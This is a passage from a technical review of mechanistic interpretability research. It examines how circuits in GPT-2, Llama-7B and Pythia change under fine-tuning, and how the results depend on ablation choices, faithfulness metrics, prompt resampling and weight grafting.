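However, the outcome of a random control isn't obvious in advance. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that models with 86.5% and 93.0% of their parameters frozen still forgot earlier tasks much as fully fine-tuned models did.

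In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) ran the kind of control that Li and colleagues' experiment lacks. They trained small models on Korean text and measured how much worse the models became at predicting English and code. Then they repeated the training with equal numbers of parameters frozen in different places. In five of six models, freezing part of the output embeddings, the vectors used to convert the final layer's output into a score for each token, prevented 31% to 51% of the forgetting. Freezing the same number of parameters in the attention and MLP layers prevented only 0.4% to 12%, so the effect in these models depended on which parameters were frozen as well as how many. The sixth model's training had collapsed.

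The choice of which output embeddings to freeze had much less effect on forgetting. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, Han and colleagues froze the 96.6% of output embeddings whose tokens were rarest in the Korean text, which prevented 68.2% of the forgetting. Freezing a random 96.6% prevented 66.4%. Two sets that large share at least 93% of their members, so there was little room for a difference. The choice did affect how much Korean the model learned. Freezing the random set reduced that learning by 4.4%, compared with 0.2% for the chosen set.

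Han and colleagues' explanation of the role of output embeddings may also apply to Li and colleagues' translation results. When a token is never the right answer, each training step lowers its score slightly, and the optimiser enlarges these small changes into full-sized updates. A model fine-tuned on English reviews never has to produce French words, so their embeddings could drift in this way. Li and colleagues count the final output as a component, and it probably belongs to every pair's shared set. If they froze the output embeddings along with it, some of the improvement in translation may have come from freezing those embeddings rather than the shared heads and MLP blocks. A run with only the output embeddings frozen would test this.

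## How the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 depends on method and data

Li and colleagues found the important edges in each fine-tuned model with one method and, for most tasks, one way of corrupting the prompts. The circuit that completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" best shows how much such choices matter. Researchers have tested it more than any other circuit in a language model and have also followed it through further training.

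### What the heads do

The right answer is the name that occurs only once, so the model must detect that "John" occurs twice and avoid predicting it. Wang, Variengien and colleagues sorted the circuit's 26 heads in GPT-2 small into seven groups, which *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili, 2025) summarises. Duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" to the first. Induction heads also detect the repetition, with the help of previous-token heads, which copy information about a name to the token after it. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) attend to the second "John" and make the name-mover heads attend less to that name. The name movers attend from the final "to" to "Mary" and raise the score of "Mary" as the next word.

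The other two groups are negative name movers, which also attend to the names but lower the score of "Mary", and backup name movers, which take over when the usual name movers are disabled.

The usual metric is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". When Wang and colleagues ablated the heads outside the circuit, the model kept 87% of this difference.

### One circuit, many faithfulness scores

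In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) kept the same circuit but changed how it was tested. In the original test, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with its average over sentences with three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". They also counted each head as part of the circuit only at certain token positions.

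| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Use values from a single three-name sentence instead of an average | Lower |
| Ignore token positions | Lower |
| Average over more three-name sentences | Higher |
| Put the repeated name first ("John and Mary", then "John") | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each sentence before averaging | Much higher |

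Some combinations scored above 100% and others below 0%. With edges and specific token positions, the median score was well over 100%. Miller and colleagues find this worrying because that version of the test most closely matches the circuit Wang and colleagues described. The drop from using a single sentence's values was statistically significant for heads but not for edges.

The order of averaging matters because the full model barely prefers "Mary" in some sentences. Suppose the full model's score differences on two sentences are 4.0 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3.2 and 0.5. Averaging the differences first gives 1.85/2.05, or 90%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence gives 80% and 500%, which average 290%. Miller and colleagues found a few sentences with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Scores for the middle half of the sentences spanned up to about 50 percentage points,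 so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

The choice of ablation also affects what the circuit has to do. Replacing a head's output with zeros removes everything the head contributes, including any information that the next word should be a name. Replacing the output with its average over similar sentences keeps that information, because all the sentences share it, so the circuit only has to choose between the names.

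Miller and colleagues demonstrated this in a tiny transformer that was compiled from a known algorithm instead of trained. At each token, the model calculates what share of the tokens so far are "x". One of its edges carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Replacing that edge's values with those from another input therefore has no effect, while replacing them with zeros breaks the model. Earlier work had tested three automatic circuit-finding methods against the circuit needed under zero ablation, although the methods themselves used values from other inputs. When the reference circuit matched the type of ablation the methods used, and two of the methods were adapted to work on edges, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

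Ablating a head by replacing its output with an average creates a further problem when we compare a base model with a fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning can change that average, so the same procedure inserts different values into the two models. A head may look more important after fine-tuning because its average has changed, even if it distinguishes between prompts exactly as before.

### Finding the circuit again with different prompts

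Miller and colleagues tested a fixed circuit, while Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, examined whether repeating a search would find the same circuit. They first patched every edge in GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time, on the indirect-object task and on the task of completing a span of years. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often close to half its mean. EAP's estimates varied more, with a standard deviation that often exceeded the mean.

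An average can still be precise with that much variation. Over 100 prompts, a standard deviation of half the mean gives a standard error of 5% of the mean, and a standard deviation equal to the mean gives 10%. But when the researcher uses a cut-off score to decide which edges belong to the circuit, changing the prompts can move edges near the cut-off in or out, even if their scores change only slightly.

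To measure the effect on whole circuits, Méloux and colleagues resampled their original prompts 100 times with replacement and ran EAP-IG on each sample. They also tried newly generated prompts and paraphrases. The table gives the average Jaccard overlap between pairs of indirect-object circuits.

| Model | Resampled prompts | New prompts | Paraphrased prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
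| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

The GPT-2 circuits had about 20 edges each, so an overlap of 0.67 means that two of them typically shared 16. That is below the threshold Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest for calling a circuit stable, which is an average overlap of 0.8 under resampling.

Resampling the old prompts changed the circuits more than generating new prompts did, which is odd because the two should have roughly similar effects when the number of prompts is equal. In Llama-3.2-1B, the circuits from resampled prompts also gave a different answer from the full model 66% of the time, compared with 15% for those from new prompts. The two tests therefore probably differed in some other way, such as the number of prompts, and the lower overlaps from resampling may overstate the instability.

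Even so, these figures show why a comparison of two models also needs a comparison of each model with itself. In the resampling test, two circuits from the same Llama model have an overlap of about 0.35. The same overlap between the circuits of a base Llama model and its fine-tuned version would therefore not by itself be evidence of extensive rewiring.

High overlap can also be uninformative. GPT-2's subject-verb agreement circuit had a perfect overlap of 1.00 under resampling, but with the default settings, that circuit has only one edge.

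### Changing the settings

Méloux and colleagues also kept the prompts fixed and changed how they scored the edges. The next table shows the results for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. The numbers of shared edges were calculated from the published overlaps, using a typical circuit size of 20 edges.

| Scoring method | Edges found | Shared with the typical circuit | Answers that differ from the full model's |
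|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, default settings | 20 | 20 | 11% |
| EAP-IG, taking the median over prompts | 20 | 20 | 11% |
| EAP-IG, patching in average values | 20 | 20 | 12% |
| Gradients at the clean and corrupted prompts only | 19 | 16 | 11% |
| EAP | 12 | 9 | 10% |
| EAP-IG, blending activations instead of embeddings | 5 | 1 | 10% |

Taking the median or patching in averages left the circuit unchanged, but changing how the gradients are estimated could replace nearly all of it. The five-edge circuit shares one edge with the typical circuit and matches the model's answers just as often. Either quite different circuits can do the task, or matching the model's answers is too easy a test. The published tables don't include results for an empty circuit, which would help decide between these explanations.

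In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, overlap with the typical indirect-object circuit fell as low as 0.07. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because every circuit in that comparison disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. There is little reason to expect circuits to overlap when they don't reproduce the model's behaviour.

When Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once on the year-span task, they found 330 circuits in GPT-2 small. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of them. Of these, 94 appeared in at least 30% of the circuits and a handful in more than 80%. A small set of edges seems to be stable while the others vary with the settings, and a single run isn't enough to distinguish them.

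The threshold has a similar effect on lists of heads. In the single-author preprint *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) selected induction heads in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model by how strongly they show their characteristic attention pattern. A threshold of 10 times the attention that an even spread would give selected 11 heads, 30 times selected six, and 50 times selected three. Ablating the three strongest produced 94% of the full effect. The strongest heads mattered at every threshold, but the length of the list depended largely on the researcher's choice. The model completed only about 4% of the test sequences correctly before ablation, so there was little performance to lose.

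Varying the method won't reveal a problem with the dataset, such as a mixture of tasks. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box, and searched for one circuit in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The circuit they found had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions. The circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on the box questions, and the one found on box questions alone scored 0.12 on addition. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 15% belonged only to the addition circuit, 55% only to the box circuit and 28% to both. A faithful circuit can therefore be a combination of two mechanisms. The same could happen with a dataset of news summaries, or even with the indirect-object task, where circuits found on one version often fail on another.

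### Fine-tuning on the circuit's own task

Chhabra and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small on indirect-object sentences for 1 to 100 epochs and searched for the circuit again at each stage, using the same manual approach as Wang and colleagues. The model's average score difference rose from about 3.5 before fine-tuning to 6.3 after one epoch, 11.6 after three and 26.8 after 100. The circuit found at each stage reproduced at least 98% of the model's score difference.

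The original circuit reached about 80% of the full score difference in the model trained for three epochs, and about 98% after 100 epochs. The newly found circuit grew from 1.95% of the model to 2.68% over the same period, but by the end the parts that Chhabra and colleagues had added to the original circuit contributed very little to the score.

Chhabra and colleagues call the main effect amplification, meaning that heads did the same job more strongly. Head 9 in layer 9, a name mover, attended less to "John" and wrote "Mary" more strongly to the output. Some backup name movers also became ordinary name movers. One of them, head 10 in layer 10, increased its direct contribution to the score from 0.4 to 1.8 in three epochs. Performance improved when Chhabra and colleagues copied the new attention patterns into the original model one head at a time. This shows that some of the changes from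 fine-tuning help with the task, which a change score can't show.

The negative name mover heads grew stronger too, even after 100 epochs. Ranking components by how much they changed could therefore put these heads near the top, even though they lower the score of the correct answer. Chhabra and colleagues link them to earlier work on how models compensate for damage, but it remains unclear why training strengthens them.

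The size of the amplification is also easy to misread, because on a typical sentence much of the change came after the model was already predicting the right name. A score difference of 3.5 makes "Mary" about 33 times as likely as "John", and a difference of 26.8 makes it more than 400 billion times as likely.

Chhabra and colleagues report that fine-tuning on general datasets also amplifies the indirect-object circuit. If so, a stronger circuit isn't evidence that a model has trained on indirect-object sentences.

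### Corrupting the task and restoring it

Chhabra and colleagues then trained the model on sentences with wrong endings. One dataset replaced the final name with a random name that wasn't in the sentence, and another replaced it with the subject, as in "Mark gave flowers to Mark". After three epochs on random names, the model still ranked "Mary" first in a test sentence where "Mary" was correct, but only narrowly. "Mary" scored 21.7, while "Elizabeth", "Melissa", "Christine" and "Stephanie", which weren't in the sentence, scored between 21.1 and 21.4.

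The name-mover heads could no longer copy the right name. Chhabra and colleagues found no new mechanism that suppressed the answer, and attributed most of the damage to changes in the circuit's existing heads. A third dataset produced no noticeable change. When the researchers retrained the corrupted models on correct sentences, the original mechanisms returned within a few epochs.

This is better evidence for localisation than a list of changed heads, because the researchers had predicted which heads each kind of corruption would affect. But they focused on heads already in the circuit, so they were more likely to notice changes there than elsewhere. Measuring how much the other heads changed would show how local the damage was.

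### Heads that change places during ordinary training

In the preprint *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied subject-verb agreement in saved checkpoints of one Pythia model with 1 billion parameters and ten with 410 million that differ in their random seeds. They found that a circuit's heads can change during pre-training even after the model has learned the task, although Chhabra and colleagues' results might suggest otherwise.

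The larger model learned agreement within 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps. It got 99.0% of test pairs right at that point and 94.8% at the end of training. To find the heads that carry the subject's number to the verb, Yao and colleagues measured each head's necessity and sufficiency. For necessity, they replaced the head's output with an average and measured how much of the preference for the right verb disappeared. For sufficiency, they swapped in the head's output from a sentence whose subject had the opposite number and measured how far the preference moved towards the other verb. The table shows the lower of the two results.

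| Training step | Layer 15, head 7 | Layer 15, head 2 | Layer 13, head 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49.4% | 30.7% | under 4% |
| 8,000 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% |

Between steps 2,000 and 143,000, one head almost dropped out and another took over, with little change in behaviour. In the smaller models, the leading head changed in six of the ten runs, and the set of the top three heads changed in all ten. Training had gone wrong for a while in two of those six runs, but the leading head also changed in four of the other eight.

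The neurons that supply these heads were more stable. In the larger model, Yao and colleagues needed about 555 MLP neurons at the subject to account for half the effect at step 2,000, but only 21 at step 18,000. Eighteen of those 21 were still in the corresponding set at the end of training. Many of the neurons that had worked through the old head gradually switched to the new one. The trend towards fewer neurons depends partly on the threshold, because at 70% instead of half, the number in this model rose again at the last checkpoint.

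Models can also learn the same task with different heads from the start. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model six times with different seeds. Every copy learned to retrieve a code word from earlier in the text, but each used different heads, so their positions in one copy don't show where to look in another. In one copy, ablating the four heads responsible cut accuracy from about 96% to 20%, while ablating four random heads in the same layer had no effect.

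### A control for continued training

Continued training alone can therefore replace some of the heads in a circuit. It is less clear how much replacement to expect during fine-tuning, which is usually much shorter than pre-training. In the larger Pythia model, the leading head stayed the same from step 18,000 onwards. Replacement may also slow as pre-training goes on, or speed up again if fine-tuning raises the learning rate.

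A copy of the base model trained on general text with matching settings is a useful control for change scores, and it would also help show how much of the change in the circuit is due to the task. Suppose the base model's circuit has an overlap of 0.50 with the task model's and 0.52 with the control's. Nearly all the change would then have happened without training on the task. If the overlap with the control were instead 0.65, close to what resampling the prompts gives, the task would be a much better explanation for the drop to 0.50.

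Before naming heads, a study should repeat its search while varying these choices, and name only the heads that keep turning up:

- **Ablation value:** zeros, averages over a small and a large set of prompts, and values from at least two kinds of corrupted prompt.
- **Unit of ablation:** whole heads and single edges, with and without specific token positions.
- **Metric:** the score difference and the share of correct answers, averaged both before and after conversion to percentages, with the spread across prompts.
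- **Scoring method:** at least two gradient estimates, with real patching for the heads that the study plans to name.
- **Threshold:** circuits half and twice the chosen size.
- **Prompts:** at least 100 resamples, a newly generated set, and separate results for each template or word order.
- **Comparison heads:** random sets with the same number of heads in the same layers.
- **Training run:** several fine-tuning seeds, and the general-text control.

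## Entity tracking in Llama-7B and its fine-tuned versions

Chhabra and colleagues trained GPT-2 on the same task whose circuit they were studying. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied a less direct effect, in which training on arithmetic made a model better at tracking which object is in which box. They found a circuit for this in the base model and tested the same attention heads in three fine-tuned versions. This is an early result, on 7-billion-parameter models from 2023.

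### Seven boxes

Each prompt describes seven boxes with one object in each, then asks what one of them contains. For example, a prompt might start with "The apple is in Box F, the key is in Box Q", describe five more boxes, and end with "Box F contains the", where the right answer is "apple". The labels are random letters, and nothing moves between boxes. Guessing among the seven objects would give an accuracy of 0.14. The descriptions name the object before the box, but the question names the box first, so the model can't answer just by finding an earlier copy of the question and continuing it.

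Vicuna-7B, Goat-7B and FLoat-7B are fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B. Vicuna was fine-tuned on conversations that chatbot users had shared. Goat and FLoat were fine-tuned on the same computer-generated arithmetic, Goat with LoRA and FLoat with full fine-tuning. On 500 entity-tracking prompts, Llama scored 0.66, Vicuna 0.67, and Goat and FLoat both 0.82. Training on arithmetic therefore improved entity tracking with either method, though the paper doesn't establish why.

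### Tracing the answer back

Path patching looks for the connections that an answer depends on, starting at the output and working backwards. For each of 300 prompts, Prakash and colleagues made a noise version with random objects, labels and question. They ran the model on the original prompt but changed what one component sent to another, using the value from the noise version. The score for that path is

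score = (p(patched) − p(original)) / p(original)

where p is the probability of the right object. If it falls from 0.60 to 0.45, the score is −0.25. The most negative scores mark the most important paths.

The search began with the heads that directly affect the output, which attended mainly to the right object. The next step was to find the heads that feed into them, and repeating this step produced four groups with 90 heads in total. Pruning removed heads that added less than 1% to the circuit's accuracy when some others in their group were also missing, which left 72.

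| Group | Token where it acts | Role | Heads before pruning | Heads after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure readers | The box's label in its description | Attend to the words describing that box | 5 | 5 |
| Position detectors | The same label in the question | Pick up the position of the right object | 25 | 20 |
| Position transmitters | The last token | Bring that position to the last token | 10 | 7 |
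| Value fetchers | The last token | Use the position to attend to the object and copy it | 50 | 40 |

The total of 72 counts a head once for each group it belongs to. Four heads belong to more than one group, so the circuit has 67 different heads out of Llama's 1,024. It also includes every MLP block, because the search covered only attention heads.

A separate experiment supports this route. Prakash and colleagues blocked the last token from attending to other tokens and found that it relied on the question's label in early layers and on the right object in later ones.

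To find out what each group of heads carries, the researchers replaced the group's output on one prompt with its output on a second prompt. Suppose the original prompt lists a document, a pot and a cross and asks about the first box, while the second prompt lists different objects and asks about its third box. If the heads carry a position, the model should answer "cross", the third object in the original list. If the heads carry the object itself, the model should name the third object in the second prompt. The researchers trained a mask to find which heads in each group produced each result. All 40 value fetchers carried the object, while five of the seven transmitters and 14 of the 20 detectors carried its position. The structure readers did not clearly carry an object, a label or a position, so their name describes only where they attend.

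"Position" seems to mean something like a place in a list of boxes. The transmitters still pointed to the intended object in 35% of cases when the second prompt began with extra words. Adding an extra box at the start reduced this to 25%, as it would if the model counted boxes. Reversing one description, so that the box came before its object, reduced it to 16%, close to chance. The best result in these tests was 38%, so the transmitters don't determine the answer on their own.

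### The same heads in three fine-tuned models

Prakash and colleagues then tested the 72-head circuit in the fine-tuned models, keeping the same heads at the same tokens and replacing every other head's output with its average. They also found new circuits of 175 heads each in Goat and FLoat, and tested those in all four models.

| Model | Full model | Llama's circuit | Goat's circuit | FLoat's circuit |
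|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Goat-7B | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| FLoat-7B | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

Llama's circuit kept 97% of Vicuna's accuracy, 89% of Goat's and 88% of FLoat's. Random circuits with the same number of heads at each position scored between 0.00 and 0.01, well below the 0.14 expected from guessing among the seven objects, so the models with random circuits can rarely have named any of them. Beating this baseline shows that the circuit contains useful heads, but a random choice of heads from the same layers would be a harder test.

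The circuit's percentages also include performance that the base model already had. Goat's accuracy was 0.16 higher than Llama's, but the original circuit's accuracy rose by only 0.07 between the two models, or 44% of the improvement. In FLoat it rose by 0.06, or 38%. These shares are rough because each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.02, but more than half of the improvement seems to depend on heads outside the original circuit.

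### Why the new circuits are larger

The circuits found from scratch in Goat and FLoat each include 54 of the original 72 heads in the same groups. Goat shares 27 of Llama's 40 value fetchers, compared with about three expected by chance. According to the published lists, five of the other 13 are among Goat's position transmitters, which act on the same token as value fetchers. Either these heads changed roles or the two groups are not clearly separated.

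Prakash and colleagues take the larger circuits as a sign that fine-tuning added components, but some of the difference in size must come from how many heads they started with. Path patching ranks heads without setting a cut-off, and they chose to start with 200 heads in each arithmetic model and 90 in Llama.

The results in Llama are stronger evidence against the idea that fine-tuning adds new components. Goat's circuit scored 0.77 in Llama, 0.11 higher than both the full model and Llama's own circuit. This test used Llama's original weights, so at least some of the extra heads in Goat's circuit were already useful before fine-tuning.

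That score also means that ablating the other heads gave Llama about two-thirds of the improvement that Goat got from arithmetic training. Prakash and colleagues suggest that some of the ablated heads work against the right answer, as GPT-2's negative name movers do. Their pruning would have discarded any such heads, because it kept only heads that help with the task. Fine-tuning may therefore have helped partly by reducing interference from heads outside the circuit. FLoat's circuit is just as large but scored only 0.69 in Llama, so the improvement from ablation depends on which heads remain.

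None of the circuits contains every head that can do the task. Goat still answered 41% of the prompts correctly without any of its 68 value fetchers, FLoat answered 51% without its 68, and Llama answered 19% without its 40. The search may have missed some heads, or backup heads may have taken over.

### Copying activations between models

In all three fine-tuned models, the groups of heads kept their roles, and the value fetchers were better at retrieving the right object. To find which step accounted for the higher accuracy, Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching. For each group of heads in Goat's circuit, the procedure is:

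1. Run Goat on a prompt and store the outputs of the heads in the group.
2. Run Llama on the same prompt, replacing the outputs of the same heads with the stored ones.
3. Let the rest of Llama finish the calculation, and record whether its answer is right.
4. Repeat over many prompts and compare the accuracy with that of the unmodified Llama.

They used all the structure reader heads, but from each of the other groups they used only the heads that carried the group's main information. They did the same with FLoat. The prompt stays the same and the model differs, unlike in ordinary patching, so any change in accuracy comes from fine-tuning.

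Copying the value fetchers' outputs alone raised Llama's accuracy to that of Goat or FLoat. Copying the position transmitters' outputs also raised it substantially, but not as far. The fine-tuned models therefore seem both to send better information about position and to retrieve the object better. Llama could use the copied outputs, so fine-tuning had not changed how the heads represent information so much that Llama's later layers couldn't use it.

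However, the method finds where an improvement becomes available to the rest of the model, but not necessarily which weights produced it. The value fetchers are in late layers, so their better outputs may come from changes in earlier components. For example, if arithmetic training had changed only an MLP block in layer 10, copying the output of a value fetcher in layer 21 into Llama could still improve the answer, even though that head's weights were unchanged.

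### Moving weights instead

Copying weights avoids some of this ambiguity. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, had already developed a method for this called grafting. Each weight in the grafted model is

grafted weight = base weight + mask × (fine-tuned weight − base weight)

where the mask is 1 for weights taken from the fine-tuned model and 0 for the rest. The aim is to find the smallest mask that still gives good performance. They start with the 0.001% of weights that changed most, let the mask's values vary continuously between 0 and 1, and take 100 training steps to reduce the grafted model's error. The weights themselves get no further training.

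They applied this to RoBERTa-base, an encoder similar to BERT, after fine-tuning it on 13 tasks such as sentiment and paraphrase detection. Grafts of at most 0.01% of the parameters, fewer than 8,500, kept at least 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy when the model had trained on 4,096 examples per label. With 64 examples per label, the grafts kept about 93% on some tasks. GPT-2 small needed grafts of 0.05% of its parameters, or about 62,000.

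Like the faithfulness ratios, these percentages include performance that doesn't come from fine-tuning. On QNLI, a task of judging whether a sentence answers a question, the fine-tuned model scored 88.0% and the graft 84.7%. The graft therefore kept 96% of the fine-tuned model's accuracy, but 91% of its improvement over the 50% expected from random guessing between two labels.

Grafting only the weights that had changed most worked much worse at these small sizes. The learned masks kept many of those weights, so the largest changes were a useful starting point for the search but a poor final selection. For most tasks, the grafted weights were concentrated in the middle layers, although representations usually change most near the output. Many were value weights, and comparing attention patterns would not reveal changes to them.

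Some of the changes left out of the graft may even hurt performance on other data. On SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the model trained on QNLI scored about 62%, while its graft scored 80%.

However, how well such small grafts work depends on how the model was trained. The main experiments used plain gradient descent with frozen word embeddings. When Panigrahi and colleagues trained on one task with AdamW, a widely used optimiser, they found no small graft that worked well unless they also penalised changes to the weights during training. Failing to find a small graft therefore doesn't mean that the task has no circuit, since training may have spread the useful changes over many weights.

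### Grafts for several tasks

Panigrahi and colleagues compared tasks by fine-tuning one RoBERTa model on eight datasets together and learning a separate mask for each. The masks overlapped little, though those for similar tasks overlapped slightly more. Grafting the weights for one sentiment dataset also helped with the other, and the same was true of two datasets for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

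Transfer didn't always work in both directions. MRPC and QQP both test whether two texts are paraphrases, but MRPC's weights helped with QQP and not the other way around. A symmetric measure of overlap, such as the Jaccard index, can't predict this difference.

The low overlap may also understate what the tasks share. If several small sets of weights work equally well, two searches can find different ones. Overlap increased when the searches started from larger masks. Combining the masks for several tasks preserved about 70% of the tasks' accuracy gains, and ten more steps of training on the masks raised this to about 80%.

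### Where the change was written

Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, extended the method to individual tokens, so a model can use fine-tuned weights for one token and base weights for the next. They taught four models invented facts about which actors had appeared together in films. They then gave the models a sentence naming one actor and checked whether the right co-star was among the five most likely next tokens.

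Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and the last token recovered nearly all of the fine-tuned performance, while using them only at all the remaining tokens recovered almost none. In some models, the name or the last token alone was enough for good performance, so the new facts can reach the answer by more than one route.

Nief and colleagues also used a control that most comparisons with a base model lack, another model trained on sentences of the same form but without the tested facts. In Gemma and Llama 3, they replaced some of this model's weights, at the last token only, with weights from the model that had learned the facts. Replacing the MLP blocks and the matrices that map attention output into the residual stream was nearly enough to recover the facts. The other attention weights mattered little because training on the form of the sentences had already adjusted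 them. A comparison with only the base model would have mixed changes from learning the form with changes from learning the facts. The main experiments used artificial sentences, and the pattern was weaker when Gemma was trained on Wikipedia articles about 20 recent films.

In *Weight Patching*, an April 2026 preprint, Sun, Zhang and colleagues compared copying activations with copying weights in base and instruction-trained Llama models of 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters. Their main example was an instruction to write in capital letters. They identified a direction in the instruction-trained model's residual stream associated with that instruction, then scored each component by how far copying it moved the base model towards that direction.

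Copying activations identified attention heads in the middle layers, while copying weights identified mostly single MLP neurons in early layers. Disabling the top heads badly impaired the behaviour, but restoring them alone recovered little of it. Restoring the early neurons recovered much more. Sun and colleagues conclude that the neurons help create a signal that the heads then gather and pass on.

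The comparison is somewhat unfavourable to heads, because it involved copying only each head's query and output weights, not the key and value weights. It also used six instructions chosen because the direction-finding method worked well on them. Even so, the result is a good reason not to assume that arithmetic training changed the value fetchers themselves. Copying Goat's weights into Llama, first one group of heads at a time and then the early MLP blocks, would test this directly.

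### Strengthening an existing mechanism

The entity-tracking results are good evidence that fine-tuning can improve a mechanism without replacing it. Much of the original circuit still works in the arithmetic models, the groups keep their roles, and Llama can use the improved outputs. Chhabra and colleagues found a similar strengthening in GPT-2, but they trained it on the task itself.

The evidence is limited to a task that the base model could already do. Llama's accuracy of 0.66 was far above chance, so there was a working mechanism to strengthen. None of the three fine-tuned models had trained on the box task, and Goat and FLoat improved at it only as a side effect. Direct training on a task that a model can't yet do might require new connections. Wang, Hu and colleagues reported that connections were reorganised when Pythia models learned arithmetic.

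Vicuna adds little evidence that fine-tuning strengthens an existing circuit, because its accuracy barely changed. The evidence comes mainly from Goat and FLoat, which share a base model and training data. Prakash and colleagues acknowledge that one task and three fine-tuned models are too few to show how common the pattern is. The prompts also share one basic format, and later work found that circuits for linking entities depend on where the entities appear.

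*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), an October preprint, makes a similar claim about existing heads. It studies models that change their answers to multiple-choice questions when the prompt contains a cue, such as a suggested answer. In the base models, the strongest of the three heads it examined ranked first or second among the heads in the layers compared for attention to the suggested letter. But the study did not patch single heads in the base models, so it can't show whether those heads already influenced the answer before further training.

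## Arithmetic in Pythia: changed connections and targeted tuning

Wang, Hu and colleagues chose tasks that the base model mostly fails, unlike those in the entity-tracking study, so fine-tuning had more to add. They also used the circuits they found to decide where to train the model, and compared the results with those from training at randomly chosen layers.

### Five tasks with low starting scores

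Most of the experiments fine-tune Pythia-1.4B, a 24-layer model, with LoRA. The scores below are percentages of correct answers before and after full fine-tuning.

| Task | Example | Questions | Base model | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction within 300 | 12 + 7 = | 5,000 | 18.3 | 79.2 |
| Multiplication and division | 26 × 15 = | 2,000 | 39.75 | 95.75 |
| Sequences | 26, 66, 106, 146, | 5,000 | 15.7 | 91.5 |
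| Least common multiple | LCM(200, 400) = | 2,500 | 18.8 | 91.4 |
| Linear functions | y = 5x + 201 for x = 1, 2, 3, 4: 206, 211, 216, | 5,000 | 32.0 | 100.0 |

The first task also has versions with limits of 100, 200, 400 and 500. Every task used 80% of its questions for training and the other 20% for both finding circuits and measuring accuracy. The training runs were short. The multiplication and division run had only about 100 updates of 32 questions each, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 50.

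Wang and colleagues ran EAP-IG on the base model and at ten checkpoints during training, and kept the top 5% of edges each time. The corrupted prompts changed one of the numbers or the operation, for example from "12 + 7" to "12 − 7". Counting edges the same way as for GPT-2 small gives about 231,000 for Pythia-1.4B, so each circuit has roughly 11,600.

### A faithful circuit in a model that is usually wrong

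Faithfulness was above 80% on most tasks, before and during training. The base model's circuit for sums within 100 scored 77.5%, and the circuits for larger sums stayed above 70%, even though the base model answered only 9.9% of sums within 500 correctly.

These scores don't show that the base model contains a working circuit for addition. Faithfulness measures how closely a circuit matches the full model, whether or not the model is right. If it were calculated from accuracy, a circuit that got 12.8% of sums within 300 right would be 70% faithful, because the base model gets only 18.3% right. Such a circuit might solve only the easiest sums and guess a number of about the right size for the rest. We should then expect many of its edges to differ from those in the fine-tuned model's circuit, because we would be comparing a way of guessing with a way of calculating.

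It is also unclear what the faithfulness score measures. The paper uses the plain ratio, with no baseline subtracted, and names KL divergence as the metric. But the formula divides by the full model's score, which would be zero because the full model's predictions have zero divergence from themselves. The paper doesn't explain how it avoided dividing by zero.

As a further check, Wang and colleagues altered between 10% and 90% of the prompts, searched for the circuit again, and measured its overlap with the original. The overlap was higher in both the base and fine-tuned models than in a network with random weights. The base model's circuit is therefore reproducible, but a trained model may well respond consistently to any prompt in a fixed format, including one it can't answer. Replacing the plus sign with an invented operator would help show how much of the circuit comes from the format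 alone.

### Counting changed edges and nodes

To measure how quickly the circuit changes, Wang and colleagues count the nodes (components) or edges that enter or leave it between one checkpoint and the next:

change rate = average number of changes per interval / number in the initial circuit

Edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes, and both changed less often as accuracy improved. For addition and subtraction, most edges that entered or left the circuit were in the middle layers, while new nodes appeared in the middle and later layers. The earliest layers changed little. The circuits for the other four tasks lay more towards the later layers.

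Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning works mainly by reorganising connections, but edges would probably change more than nodes under almost any disturbance, because a node stays in the circuit as long as one of its edges does. Pythia-1.4B has only 408 heads and MLP blocks, so a circuit of 11,600 edges has about 28 for each head or block. If a head lost 27 of its 28 edges and gained 27 others, that would count as 54 edge changes and no node changes.

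An edge near the cut-off also adds to the rate each time it crosses, so the rate can be high without the first and last circuits being very different. The study has no general-text control to compare the rate with.

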